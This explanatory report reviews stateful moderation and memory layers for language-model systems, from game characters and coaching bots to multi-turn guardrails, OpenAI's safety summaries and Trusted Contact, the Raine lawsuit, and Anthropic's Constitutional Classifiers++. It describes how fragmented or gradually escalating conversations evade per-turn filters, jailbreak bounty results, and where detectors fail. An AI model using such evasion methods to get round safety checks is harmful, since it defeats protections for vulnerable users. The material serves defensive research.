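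Retrieving memories by similarity does not filter out false statements. If a suspect first claims to have been at home on Thursday and later admits to being at the docks, both statements will match a question about Thursday. The prompt may contain either or both, and the model needs dates in the summaries to tell which came later. PANGeA stores dates with its memories.

### What PANGeA's test measured

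Buongiorno and colleagues tested the rule check in ten game scenarios, from westerns to science fiction. GPT-4 wrote inputs that didn't belong in the game, such as mentions of modern technology and attempts to defy physics or take control of other characters. With the full system, Llama-3 8B handled 98% of these inputs correctly, up from 28%, and GPT-4 handled 99% correctly, up from 71%.

For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the generated rules alone were about enough, and adding the yes-or-no check brought no statistically significant improvement. The check mattered for the small Llama model, which without it could go along with a player who broke the rules, even with the rules in its prompt.

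GPT-4 also graded the results. To justify this, the team gave 80 inputs and PANGeA's replies to 30 game design experts and ran GPT-4 on them 30 times. The majority verdicts agreed in 79 cases. But nearly all the verdicts fell into a single category, presumably approval, so a grader that approved everything would have agreed with the experts almost as often. The team also reports an adjusted agreement of 0.975, but the formula, 2P − 1, where P is the raw agreement, only rescales the 79 out of 80. The agreement doesn't show that GPT-4 can recognise a bad reply, which it had to do constantly when grading Llama-3 8B without the rules.

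The team never measured false alarms, which is a larger gap. Every test input was out of scope, so a character that corrected the player after every line would have scored 100%. Most of what people type in a game is acceptable, and some of it is bound to be near the edge of the rules. If a player types 200 acceptable lines and the check flags 5% of them, the characters will wrongly scold the player ten times.

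The test didn't cover the memory either. The evidence for it is a demonstration in which a suspect says where they were last Thursday and confirms the same location several turns later. This shows the memory can work, but not how often it does.

### Letting a model write to the record

A model can fill in fields that ordinary code can't extract from free text, but the code then needs some protection against the model's mistakes. In *GROW*, Shah, Lalwani and Salam (2026) built a coaching chatbot for university students with introduction, goal-setting and active coaching phases. The software stores the current phase and uses a different prompt for each one.

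The model can write to the database only by calling a tool named saveProfile, and code checks each call before anything changes. The data must have the right format, and the fields must belong to the current phase. The code also looks for duplicate writes and refuses to save a completed section again. A stray remark during coaching therefore shouldn't overwrite what the student said about their values in the introduction.

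These checks can confirm that an entry has the right form, but not that it is true. One student in the paper's examples plans to play the guitar for ten minutes a day. If the model recorded 100 minutes, a check that accepted any number would miss the error. The ban on saving a completed section again could then make the mistake harder to correct.

GROW's dashboard offers some protection because students can see and adjust their goals there. The transcript would help too, but the paper is inconsistent about whether the system keeps it. One passage contrasts the saved profile with storing full transcripts, while another describes keeping conversation logs with personal details removed where possible.

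Thirty students used GROW for a week. Several praised its memory, and one was pleased that it "remembered that I had midterms". Another complained that it set goals "but did not adapt". Shah and colleagues had no control group and didn't measure how accurate the stored profiles were, so the study is better evidence that students value being remembered than that the record is reliable.

Games can apply the same division of labour to their rules. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes IF:CARGO, in which players state rules in ordinary language. A model translates the rules into a limited set of commands, and the game engine, which keeps control of the game's state, validates each command before executing it.

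### A small model that manages the memory

*MARS* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) is designed for assistants that people use over many sessions. A model infers the state again at every turn. In the paper's example, a user wants the final version of a product announcement. The launch date has moved from May 12 to May 19, and the user asked much earlier for exactly three paragraphs. The prompt should include the old instruction about length but not the old date.

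A controller with seven billion parameters reads each new message and fills in a form without writing any of the reply. It records whether the message continues the current topic, whether the user is exploring, revising or checking something, and whether the reply needs older material. It also suggests retrieving three, five or eight old passages. Fixed rules use the form to select memories, and the form also influences which model writes the reply.

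Code replaces any value that isn't permitted. If it can't parse the form at all, it uses cautious defaults. For a message that looks like a revision, the default is to treat the topic as unchanged and include the memory. This is sensible because an unnecessary memory adds a few tokens, while a missing one can ruin the answer.

On RealMem, a test with 1,415 questions about long histories, MARS scored 0.741 out of 1, which is 98.2% of the 0.754 that GPT-4o scored with the full history. The calls to the controller and the answering models cost $26.65, compared with $184.40 for GPT-4o. Adding the cost of the model that grades each reply so that MARS can improve its choices brought the total to about 18% of GPT-4o's.

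It is less clear that the controller caused the improvement. On a smaller set of 473 turns, a version that skipped the controller's state and retrieved the memories most similar to the message scored 0.739. The full system scored 0.744 and cost about a quarter more. Using only recent memories without the controller's state lowered the score to 0.624. Finding relevant old material clearly matters, but ordinary similarity search produced most of the gain over using only recent memories.

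In shorter conversations, models given the full transcript did better. On 245 scenarios from the MultiChallenge test, MARS passed 58, while GPT-4o passed 64 and Qwen2.5 72B passed 67 with the full transcript in the prompt. Selecting memories makes more sense when the history is long enough to be expensive to process. The models tested are old, and a newer one might make better use of a full history, but the operator would still have to pay for it.

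The controller's decisions also depend on details that shouldn't matter. Wang and colleagues reworded its prompt without changing the meaning and ran the controller on 150 saved situations. In 10% of them, the system reached a different decision about whether the user had started a new topic. Replacing the controller with another model of the same size changed 17% of these decisions. Updating the controller is therefore likely to change some of what the assistant remembers, even if the stored history is identical.

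### Contradictions in interactive stories

Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, test consistency directly with NCP-Bench, a benchmark of interactive stories based on 100 film synopses. One model narrates while another plays a character and tries plausible but awkward actions, such as accusing someone before there is any evidence.

The benchmark describes the state at turn t as

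s_t = (F_t, i_t, C, R).

F_t is a ledger of currently true facts, such as "the door is locked". R is the expected course of the plot, and i_t is the point the story has reached. C is a set of commitments, such as that the betrayal must come after the alliance. C and R stay fixed, while the ledger changes as the story develops. When a fact stops being true, the benchmark marks it as negated and keeps it as a record of the change.

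After each reply from the narrator, other model calls check whether it contradicts the ledger, breaks a commitment or ignores the player's action. A second check has to confirm any problem before the story ends. Stories last at most 100 turns.

| Narrator | Average turns | Contradicted a fact | Broke a commitment | Ignored the player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.9 | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.8 | 64% | 32% | 11% |
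| Qwen3-235B | 16.8 | 68% | 33% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.9 | 55% | 32% | 23% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 7.9 | 65% | 47% | 12% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.9 | 66% | 54% | 11% |

After 20 turns, 42% of GPT-5.2's stories still had no confirmed problems, which is what a constant failure rate of about 4% per turn would produce. A tester who tried only the first few turns could easily miss these problems.

Awkward players explain only some of the failures. With a cooperative player instead of an awkward one, GPT-4o-mini's stories lasted 46 turns on average rather than 22, but the share that contradicted a fact fell only from 60% to 56%. The automatic judging seems reasonably sound, since human experts disputed four of the 100 GPT-4o-mini results they reviewed. However, some judge models were stricter than others, and the share of the same narrator's stories judged to have broken commitments ranged from 26%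 to 41%.

Adding HiAgent, a memory system that condenses earlier events, to GPT-4o-mini reduced broken commitments from 26% to 4%. Contradicted facts barely changed, falling from 60% to 59%, but the share of stories in which the narrator ignored the player rose from 13% to 38%. Ma and colleagues suggest that condensing the player's actions into general descriptions loses details needed for a good reply. Keeping recent turns word for word, as PANGeA does, might avoid this, but nobody has tested it on the benchmark.

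### When a user says "you told me earlier"

Suppose a pharmacy customer writes, "You told me earlier that I could take double the dose." The assistant never gave this advice.

If the whole transcript is in the prompt, the model can check a user's claim about earlier turns against its own replies, but it may still accept a false one. Ma and colleagues observe that models often accept a player's false claim, such as having already taken a key from a locked room, and rewrite the story to fit. If the layer has trimmed the transcript, the model can't tell a false claim from a true one about a missing turn.

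If a user claims that the assistant stated a certain dose earlier, code can check this against an event log instead of relying on the model to reject false claims. The code can look up every dose the assistant stated and put the exact figures in the prompt or in a prewritten reply. This works only if every dose passes through a logged action. If the model can also mention doses in its own words, a missing event doesn't prove that the assistant never stated the dose.

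A field such as "dose given: two tablets" is even easier to check, but it covers only what the designer foresaw. The pharmacy is unlikely to have a field for whether the assistant ever discussed alcohol. A field also loses any different dose the assistant gave earlier, unless the system keeps old values, as NCP-Bench does with negated facts.

A summary is the weakest evidence of what was said in a session. "The customer asked about doses and received advice" is consistent with both what the customer claims was said and what was actually said. The next summary could even state the customer's claim as fact, for instance "The customer may take double the dose." The instructions for writing summaries should therefore require the model to record who said what, and the layer should keep the original messages in case of a dispute.

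PANGeA's rule check might not catch the claim, because a false statement about the past doesn't necessarily break a rule of the game. The pharmacy could add a rule that requires the system to look up the record before replying to claims about earlier advice.

The lookup won't always show whether the assistant gave the advice. Wrongly believing the customer does little harm, because the assistant can still give the leaflet's dose, but if it wrongly denies giving the advice, it may dismiss someone who has already taken too much. Unless the record is complete, the assistant should state the correct dose, ask whether the customer has taken more, and offer to connect them to a pharmacist.

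## Judging risk across a whole conversation

A conversation can break a safety policy even if every turn in it looks acceptable. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, call this conversational risk accumulation. Let g_i be the risk score that a filter gives turn i without reading any other turn, and let τ be the score at which it flags a turn. A conversation of n turns meets the definition if it violates the policy as a whole and yet

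max(g_1, …, g_n) < τ.

The definition also requires that some score computed from the history reach its own threshold. Taken literally, this requirement excludes nothing, because a score that flagged every conversation would meet it. A history-based check is useful only if it flags these conversations without flagging most harmless ones.

The pharmacy's visitor in distress shows how two clues together can indicate a much higher risk than either does alone. Suppose one customer in 10,000 is in danger. People in danger are 10 times as likely as others to ask how much of a painkiller is safe, and 200 times as likely to write that they see no point in going on. The question alone implies a 0.1% chance of danger, and the remark alone implies 2%. If the clues are independent, together they imply about 17%. A filter that judges each message separately and flags those with at least a 10% chance of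 danger would pass both, although the conversation as a whole is well above that threshold.

A distress variable in a written flow doesn't fully solve this, because the variable stays unset if the system misreads the remark. A conversation-level check can reconsider the remark when the user asks about the dose.

### How risk builds up

Mishra and colleagues list five ways in which acceptable turns can add up to a violation:

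- Fragmentation: the user collects restricted information in pieces, each of which is acceptable by itself.
- Behavioural conditioning: the user's persistence gradually makes the model more willing to comply.
- Aggregation leakage: the assistant reveals separate facts about a person that together identify or expose them.
- Intent drift: the purpose of the conversation moves in small steps from something permitted to something forbidden.
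- Context poisoning: misleading text in the history affects later replies because the model trusts it.

The visitor in distress doesn't fit any of the five kinds well. Their earlier remark changes what an ordinary question means, but they aren't wearing the model down or assembling anything, and the dose on the leaflet is public. A detector for the five kinds could therefore work as intended and still miss the case that matters most to the pharmacy.

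### Three signals and one score

The framework runs beside the ordinary filters and computes three signals after each turn. Drift compares the user's opening purpose with a summary of where the conversation stands now. If e_0 and e_t are the embeddings of the two texts, then

S1 = 1 − (e_0 · e_t) / (|e_0| |e_t|).

This is one minus the cosine similarity that PANGeA uses to search its memories. It ranges from 0 to 2, so the program halves it. Unrelated texts usually have a cosine near 0, so the halved value rarely rises far above 0.5.

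The signal for accumulated disclosures tracks what the assistant's replies have revealed. The program lists the people, organisations and places in the replies and records which attributes of each have come out. For a person, these might be name, employer, role, location, schedule and contact details. Each attribute has a weight, from 0.05 for public information to 0.35 for restricted information. If w_k is the weight revealed so far about entity k, W_k the most that could be revealed and a_k the share of its attributes that are out, then

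S2 = Σ w_k a_k² / Σ W_k.

For one person with six equally weighted attributes, this comes to 0.13 after three disclosures, 0.58 after five and 1 after all six. The last few facts add the most, which makes sense because a nearly complete profile reveals much more than half of one.

The third signal, S3, measures whether the model is refusing less often. The program uses a list of keywords to identify replies that refuse or hedge, and fits a straight line to the refusals in a window of six turns. S3 is the slope of that line with its sign reversed, so it is positive when refusals become rarer. A sigmoid function converts it to a number between 0 and 1. The signal is slow because it needs at least six turns after the decline begins.

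With all three signals on a scale from 0 to 1, the default score is

score = 0.35·S1 + 0.45·S2 + 0.20·S3.

If the signals are 0.30, 0.60 and 0.60, the score is 0.105 + 0.270 + 0.120 = 0.495, which is above the warning level of 0.45. Accumulated disclosures have a separate warning level of 0.20, so this conversation would probably have triggered a warning earlier.

A moderator layer can respond to a warning in stages. Mishra and colleagues suggest first asking the user what they are trying to do, then adding confirmations or identity checks, then moving to stricter instructions or a more cautious model. The layer would end the conversation only if the risk persisted.

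For the visitor in distress, S2 is zero because the assistant has revealed nothing about anyone. S3 is 0.5, the value the sigmoid gives when the refusal rate is steady. Even with drift at 0.30, the score is only 0.205. A parent who asked about opening hours and then about the dose would get much the same score, so the framework can't distinguish the two any better than a filter that reads one message.

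### Results on synthetic conversations

To test the framework, Mishra and colleagues generated 1,200 conversations of eight turns each. Half contained fragmentation, conditioning or aggregation, and the rest were harmless conversations on similar topics. They report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and well below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank harmless conversations as riskier.

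The weighted score had an AUROC of 0.60. To catch 90% of the harmful conversations, it had to flag 67% of the harmless ones. The AUROC fell to 0.57 when a language model paraphrased the conversations, and to 0.52 on a larger set with two more kinds of risk. The best weights the researchers found raised this last figure to 0.78, but the score then relied almost entirely on one of its three original signals, with a weight of 0.95 on falling refusals, 0.05 on disclosures and zero on drift.

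Results varied widely around the average. The score was almost perfect on fragmentation (0.985) and perfect on conditioning, but on aggregation it usually ranked harmless conversations as riskier than harmful ones, with an AUROC of 0.16. Those harmless conversations were about historical figures such as Marie Curie, and the software recognised more names in them than in the harmful conversations, which used fictional people, so the score was measuring how many famous names a conversation contained. A real assistant would face the same problem whenever a student asked for help with a biography.

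The researchers also trained a small neural network, CRA-Net, with about 52,000 parameters. At each turn it takes eight numbers as input, including the three signals, the length of the reply and the score from an ordinary filter, and it keeps a memory of earlier turns. Its AUROC was 0.993 on the original conversations and 0.829 on the paraphrased ones, so it had partly learned the wording of the templates. A variant trained to ignore the kind of risk scored 0.919 on both.

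CRA-Net does badly on kinds of risk missing from its training. When it was trained only on fragmentation and conditioning, its AUROC on aggregation was 0.000, meaning every harmless conversation scored higher than every harmful one. Training on four kinds and testing on a fifth gave an average AUROC of 0.63. This is a serious limitation because operators can't list every way a conversation might go wrong.

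Language models that read the whole transcript did far better without any training on the benchmark. GPT-4o-mini reached 1.000 on the three-kind set. On the larger set, small versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, which also screen single messages, reached 0.996 and 0.992. However, the definition requires that a guard reading one turn at a time would miss these conversations, and the results don't establish this because the comparison includes no such guard.

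### Results on conversations written by people

A harder test used 222 ordinary chats and 750 conversations in which people had gradually escalated towards something harmful. All had three user turns. CRA-Net had trained only on the synthetic conversations.

| Detector | What it reads | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | Whole transcript | 0.997 |
| CRA-Net, variant | Eight numbers per turn | 0.929 |
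| CRA-Net | Eight numbers per turn | 0.919 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion parameters | Whole transcript | 0.695 |
| Drift alone | Opening and current state | 0.616 |
| Weighted score | Three signals | 0.063 |

The last row makes the other results harder to interpret. If the weighted score were reversed, so that low values counted as risky, its AUROC would be 0.937, higher than either version of CRA-Net, even though the reversed score makes no sense as a safety rule. The harmful and harmless conversations come from different collections, so some superficial difference probably makes the two groups easy to tell apart. CRA-Net may be relying partly on that difference too.

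A model that ranks conversations well by risk can still make poor decisions about which ones to flag. With the threshold chosen on synthetic data, CRA-Net caught only 21% of the harmful human conversations and wrongly flagged 1.8% of the ordinary ones. To catch 90%, it would have to flag about 16% of ordinary conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, that would produce roughly 180 false alarms for every harmful conversation caught.

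Mishra and colleagues instead recommend using ordinary chats to choose the threshold, as they did for their headline result. With a threshold of 0.492, the CRA-Net variant caught every harmful synthetic conversation and flagged none of 1,000 ordinary chats. But they report that a lower threshold, 0.476, caught only 90% of the harmful conversations and flagged every ordinary chat. Raising a threshold can't make a detector catch more, so the figures can't all come from the same set of scores. Even if the favourable result is correct, a gap of only 0.016 between flagging every ordinary chat and flagging none would be risky in practice.

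An older dataset, CoSafe, shows how easily conversation length can produce a misleading result. Its 750 gradually escalating conversations all have three user turns and its 1,050 comparison conversations all have one, so counting turns alone gives a perfect AUROC of 1. The weighted score's AUROC was 0.9999 on this dataset, but it fell to 0.083 when the researchers compared the same 750 conversations with ordinary chats of equal length. They report both figures and don't treat the first as evidence that the score works. A buyer who sees a near-perfect result for a conversation-level detector should first check whether the harmful conversations were longer than the comparison ones.

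### Is hand-made state worth keeping?

The three signals are an example of hand-made state, in which designers decide beforehand what the layer should measure. A guard model that reads the transcript doesn't require that decision. Qwen3Guard was also much more accurate in these tests, but Llama Guard scored 0.695, so an operator can't assume that every guard model will perform well.

Hand-made state saves less time than CRA-Net's scoring speed suggests. CRA-Net scores an eight-turn conversation in 0.2 milliseconds, but computing the signals it needs took 73 milliseconds per turn. Llama Guard read the whole eight-turn transcript in 84 milliseconds. After 128 turns, computing the signals took 1.7 seconds, because the program reprocessed the entire conversation each time. Better code could avoid much of that. Mishra and colleagues also estimate that Qwen3Guard takes about 1.2 seconds per conversation,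 but their table of timings has no entry for it.

They rule out GPT-4o-mini for routine use as too slow and expensive, at one to three seconds and about $0.0003 per conversation. At that price, checking a million conversations would cost $300. Checking after each of eight turns would cost about four and a half times as much, or $1,350, because the model would reread a growing transcript each time. Many businesses could still afford that. Sending customers' conversations to another company may be a bigger objection, which operators can avoid by running a guard on their own machines.

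A better argument for hand-made state is that its warnings can be explained. Each warning can come with a certificate that lists how much each signal contributed and, for example, when refusals began to decline. An auditor can recompute these numbers, whereas a language model's explanation may not reflect what caused its verdict. But a reviewer deciding whether a customer needs help would probably rather see the two messages that caused concern than a drift contribution of 0.28.

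If a conversation fits in the context window, the pharmacy would do better to give a tested guard model the whole transcript. The pharmacy should still keep a distress field for the dose flow to check. The guard can set that field, which can then stay set even if the customer changes the subject. A separate record becomes more important when the earlier warning is in a conversation that is no longer in the model's context.

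### OpenAI's safety summaries

A ChatGPT user might mention suicidal thoughts in one conversation and ask an apparently ordinary question in a new one the next day. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how the company connects the two. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short, factual notes, called safety summaries, about earlier context that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. When OpenAI announced the summaries in May 2026, they covered suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

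ChatGPT uses a summary only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern. It may then try to calm the situation, withhold details or direct the user to help. OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited but unspecified time and says they aren't meant for personalisation or general memory. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a summary, how much earlier context to include and how long the model should take it into account.

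OpenAI tested the changes on difficult conversations that imitate high-risk situations:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% improvement | 16% improvement |
| Across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

The figures measure how often the model gave the intended safe response, but OpenAI doesn't publish the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean going from 20% to 30%, which leaves 70% of cases without a safe response, or from 60% to 90%, which leaves 10%. The announcement also covers new training and policies, so the gains aren't due to the summaries alone. The training probably accounts for most of the improvement within a single conversation, because the model can usually read the earlier messages there without a summary.

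The company also ran more than 4,000 evaluations of the summaries, which averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is more worrying because the model may read a mistaken summary in a later conversation without the original messages that would correct it. If a user asked about a friend's suicidal thoughts and the summary attributed them to the user, ChatGPT could become oddly guarded about harmless questions.

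OpenAI found that users in everyday chats had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but the people most likely to get an unnecessary warning are those who discuss self-harm for legitimate reasons, such as nurses, novelists and bereaved relatives. Problems for them would barely affect an average over everyday chats.

### Actions outside the chat

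Everything a moderator layer does in the conversation depends on the user reading the reply and acting on it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) presents an optional feature that can bring in someone else. An adult user nominates another adult, such as a friend or relative, who has a week to accept the invitation. If the monitoring software later detects a serious self-harm concern, the process is as follows:

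1. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with them directly and suggests ways to begin.
2. A small team of trained people reviews the situation.
3. If the reviewers agree that the concern may be serious, the contact receives a short message by email, text or app. It gives the general reason and asks them to check in, but contains no details or transcripts from the chat.

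OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour. The reviewers are a second check for false alarms. Mistakenly alerting a friend or parent does more harm than showing an unnecessary helpline number, because it reveals something the user may not have wanted them to know.

An hour may be too long in an emergency, so the feature can't replace the immediate offer of a crisis line, and OpenAI doesn't present it as a replacement. It also helps only people who set it up beforehand and have someone to nominate. A user can remove the contact at any time, which is reasonable for a voluntary feature but lets someone who wants to be left alone switch the protection off.

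Parents who link their account to a teenager's can already receive similar alerts. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) states that the company notifies the police if conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to other people. In these cases, too, trained staff assess the flagged conversation in context before the company alerts anyone outside it.

The pharmacy has a simpler option because customers already expect to talk to its staff. If a pharmacist is available, the assistant could offer to connect the visitor immediately, and the pharmacist could read the conversation if the visitor agreed.

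### Flagged messages in the Raine case

A system can detect a risk without acting on it, and a lawsuit against OpenAI is largely about this problem. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. That August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

The complaint quoted in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to over 20 a week by April 2025. Fortune (2025) reports the same total and adds that the chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not.

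If these figures are correct, most of the case falls outside the definition of conversational risk accumulation. Twenty-three messages scored above 90%, so a filter that scored messages individually would have flagged them at almost any sensible threshold. A better detector would have changed little unless some part of the system responded to its flags. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI could identify and stop dangerous conversations and direct users to help.

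The complaint says that OpenAI's moderation service scored the last image Adam uploaded, on the day he died, at 0% for self-harm risk. Someone who had read the earlier messages would have understood the image very differently. The alleged failures therefore include a detector that missed the meaning of an image, as well as earlier detections that led to too little action.

The Raines want OpenAI to end conversations automatically when users discuss methods of self-harm. This would be easy to enforce in code, and it would stop the model from producing anything worse. But it could leave a person alone at the most dangerous moment, so a layer that ends the chat should at least show a prewritten message with a way to reach someone. In October 2025, the family's side announced an amended complaint, which alleges that before Adam's death OpenAI twice removed suicide prevention safeguards to increase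 engagement (*News Alert*, 2025).

OpenAI denies responsibility. In a November 2025 court filing, reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company called the death a tragedy but said it "was not caused by ChatGPT". OpenAI said the chatbot had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had told it about significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, dating from several years before he used it.

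The 100 referrals are evidence that the system often responded, and that recognising distress was not the main difficulty. A helpline number may be the right answer the first time, but by the fiftieth there is good reason to think the message isn't working and to try something else, such as involving a person. An ordinary counter in the session state would be enough to trigger that change.

No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', be coordinated, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August another judge, Ethan P. Schulman, appointed lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side of the coordinated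 cases. Families were still pursuing their claims in San Francisco on December 1, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026).

OpenAI's defence in another case separates the two steps. A woman is suing the company in a Florida federal court over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Better records of risk would make the first argument harder to use, but the second would apply even if the company had known. If courts accepted the first argument but rejected the second, companies might have a reason to look less closely at their users' conversations.

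### Privacy of risk records

A record of suicidal thoughts is among the most sensitive things an operator can hold about a user. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy and that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. People who expect a stranger to read their words may feel embarrassed, and may not mention their distress at all, in which case no detector can help them.

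OpenAI responds by limiting what it records and who can see it. It says the staff who review flagged conversations have restricted access, work in secure systems and must keep what they read confidential. Safety summaries are narrow and temporary, and a trusted contact never receives the chat itself. These limits reduce the harm from a leak or a mistaken alert, but they don't resolve the complaint about consent. Users agree to notifications when they choose a trusted contact, but OpenAI can create a safety summary without the user asking for one. OpenAI doesn't say in its announcement whether users can read or correct these summaries.

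A short summary is easier to search than the transcript the company already stores, and it can influence later conversations in which the user never raises the subject. It can also turn an ambiguous remark into a statement about a person. "The customer wrote that they saw no point in going on" is much safer to store than "the customer is suicidal", because a later reader can still see that the remark might have meant something else.

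The Raines allege that flagged messages increased over about four months. A system that deleted everything after each conversation could not have detected that increase, but detecting it would not have required keeping four months of private messages. A weekly count of flags, which contains no text, would have been enough. Even without earlier weeks for comparison, 20 flags in one week should prompt a review.

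Both sides in the Raine case also rely on the full transcripts. The complaint draws on Adam's chat logs, and OpenAI bases its defence on what it calls a "full reading of his chat history".

The pharmacy needs much less than OpenAI does. Its distress field can expire when the session ends, since most visitors are anonymous and won't return to the same conversation. During the session, only the code that selects the reply needs to read the field. If the visitor accepts the offer to speak to a pharmacist, the assistant can ask whether to pass on the conversation so they don't have to repeat everything.

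## Checking the reply before the user sees it

An output filter checks the model's reply before or while the user reads it. An input filter checks only the user's message, which doesn't determine what the model will write. The same question about painkillers might produce the dose on the leaflet, a suggestion to ask the pharmacist, or a dose ten times too high. An output filter can block the overdose and let either of the other replies through.

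Checking the reply can also catch faults unrelated to the user's intentions, such as an invented closing time or another customer's details. But the model has to run first, so the operator pays for replies that users never see. And if the model reserved a medicine before it wrote the reply, withholding the reply doesn't cancel the reservation, so actions need separate checks.

Guard models perform about as unevenly on replies as on users' messages. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) lists F1 scores, averaged over six test sets, for several guards that read the finished reply. WildGuard, with seven billion parameters, scores 81%, Llama Guard 4 scores 69% and a nine-billion-parameter ShieldGemma scores 62%. Llama Guard 3 scores 90% on one test set and 45% on another.

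### The reply alone or the whole exchange

The dose printed in a medicine's leaflet is a good answer for a worried parent but a bad one for a visitor in distress. A filter that reads only the reply can't tell these users apart any better than one that reads only the question, so it also needs to read the whole conversation.

Anthropic changed its filters to read the reply together with the user's message. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the company's first system, in which one classifier read the message and another read the reply by itself. Their training examples were generated using a written set of rules, called the constitution, about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which reads the message first and then reads the reply as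 it is generated, together with the message.

In a bounty programme run by Anthropic, testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the pair of classifiers and 2 in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier, which is less than half the rate. The difference may be due to chance, because at the pair's rate 226,000 attempts would produce about four weaknesses on average, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time. The better reason to expect an improvement is that the exchange classifier receives the user's message as well as everything the reply-only classifier received. It cost 50% more to run than the pair.

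### Replies that appear word by word

Chat assistants usually stream their replies, showing each word as the model produces it. This lets the user start reading at once, but the moderator layer has to judge unfinished text. The layer can hold the reply back until it is complete, check it in pieces, or show it immediately and withdraw it if it fails the check.

Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second and a reply has 600 tokens. If the system holds back the whole reply to check it, the user waits 12 seconds, plus the time for the check, before seeing any text. For a 30-token reservation notice the wait is under a second, so short replies hardly need streaming.

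If the layer releases the long reply in pieces of 25 tokens, the wait before the first words drops to about half a second, but the filter has to classify fragments. "You can take a second dose straight away" is alarming until the next piece adds "only if a doctor has told you to". False alarms also add up over the 24 pieces, as they do when an input filter splits a long message into windows.

Withdrawing a reply doesn't make the user wait, but they may already have read or copied it. A reply that disappears partway through is also confusing, and could feel like rejection to someone in distress. Withdrawal does keep the text out of the record if the layer deletes it there too.

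How much of a reply a filter needs to read depends partly on its training. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) presents a monitor trained on 29,000 pairs of prompts and replies with a label for every token. After reading the first 18% of a reply's tokens on average, it performed at least 95% as well as filters that read whole replies. In the 600-token reply, that would be about 108 tokens, or a short paragraph, which the user would have read unless the layer held it back. StreamGuard, the system in *Predict, Don't React*, tries to forecast from the partial reply whether harmful content is coming. It updates its forecast after every token and uses a rule meant to keep a momentary spike in its estimate of harm from stopping the reply.

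The pharmacy could stream answers about parking and opening hours, but hold any reply that mentions a dose or follows a sign of distress until it has been checked. Those replies are short, so few customers would notice the delay.

### One exchange through Constitutional Classifiers++

The exchange classifier was too expensive to run on everything, so Cunningham and colleagues put a much cheaper check in front of it. This is a linear probe, a small classifier whose input is the model's internal activity instead of its text. As a language model processes a token, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers, the activations, which the later layers use. If a_t is the list of all these numbers at token t, the probe computes

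z_t = w · a_t + b
p_t = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t)).

Training on labelled exchanges sets the weights w and the constant b. The probe is linear because z_t, the logit, is a weighted sum. The second line turns the logit into a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the exchange is to be harmful. A logit of zero corresponds to an estimate of 50%.

A probe that reads the model's activations adds almost no computation, because the model computes those activations anyway. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

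Suppose a student asks Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model this system guards, how nerve agents affect the body.

1. As Claude reads the question and writes its answer, the probe computes a logit at every token. The system keeps a running average, so one odd token can't raise the alarm.
2. If the average stays below a threshold, nothing else happens and the answer streams as usual.
3. If it crosses the threshold, the exchange goes to a larger classifier, which Anthropic made by further training of Claude Haiku 4.5. This classifier reads the text of the question and of the answer so far.
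4. The system combines the two logits: z = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier.
5. If the combined score is too high, the system blocks the answer. Otherwise the answer continues.

In a made-up example, the subject matter raises the probe's logit to 1.0, but the larger classifier recognises textbook physiology and returns −3.0. The combined logit is −0.80, a probability of 31%. If the cut-off were 50%, the student would get the full answer. If the classifier had returned 2.0 instead, the combined probability would be 81% and the system would stop the answer.

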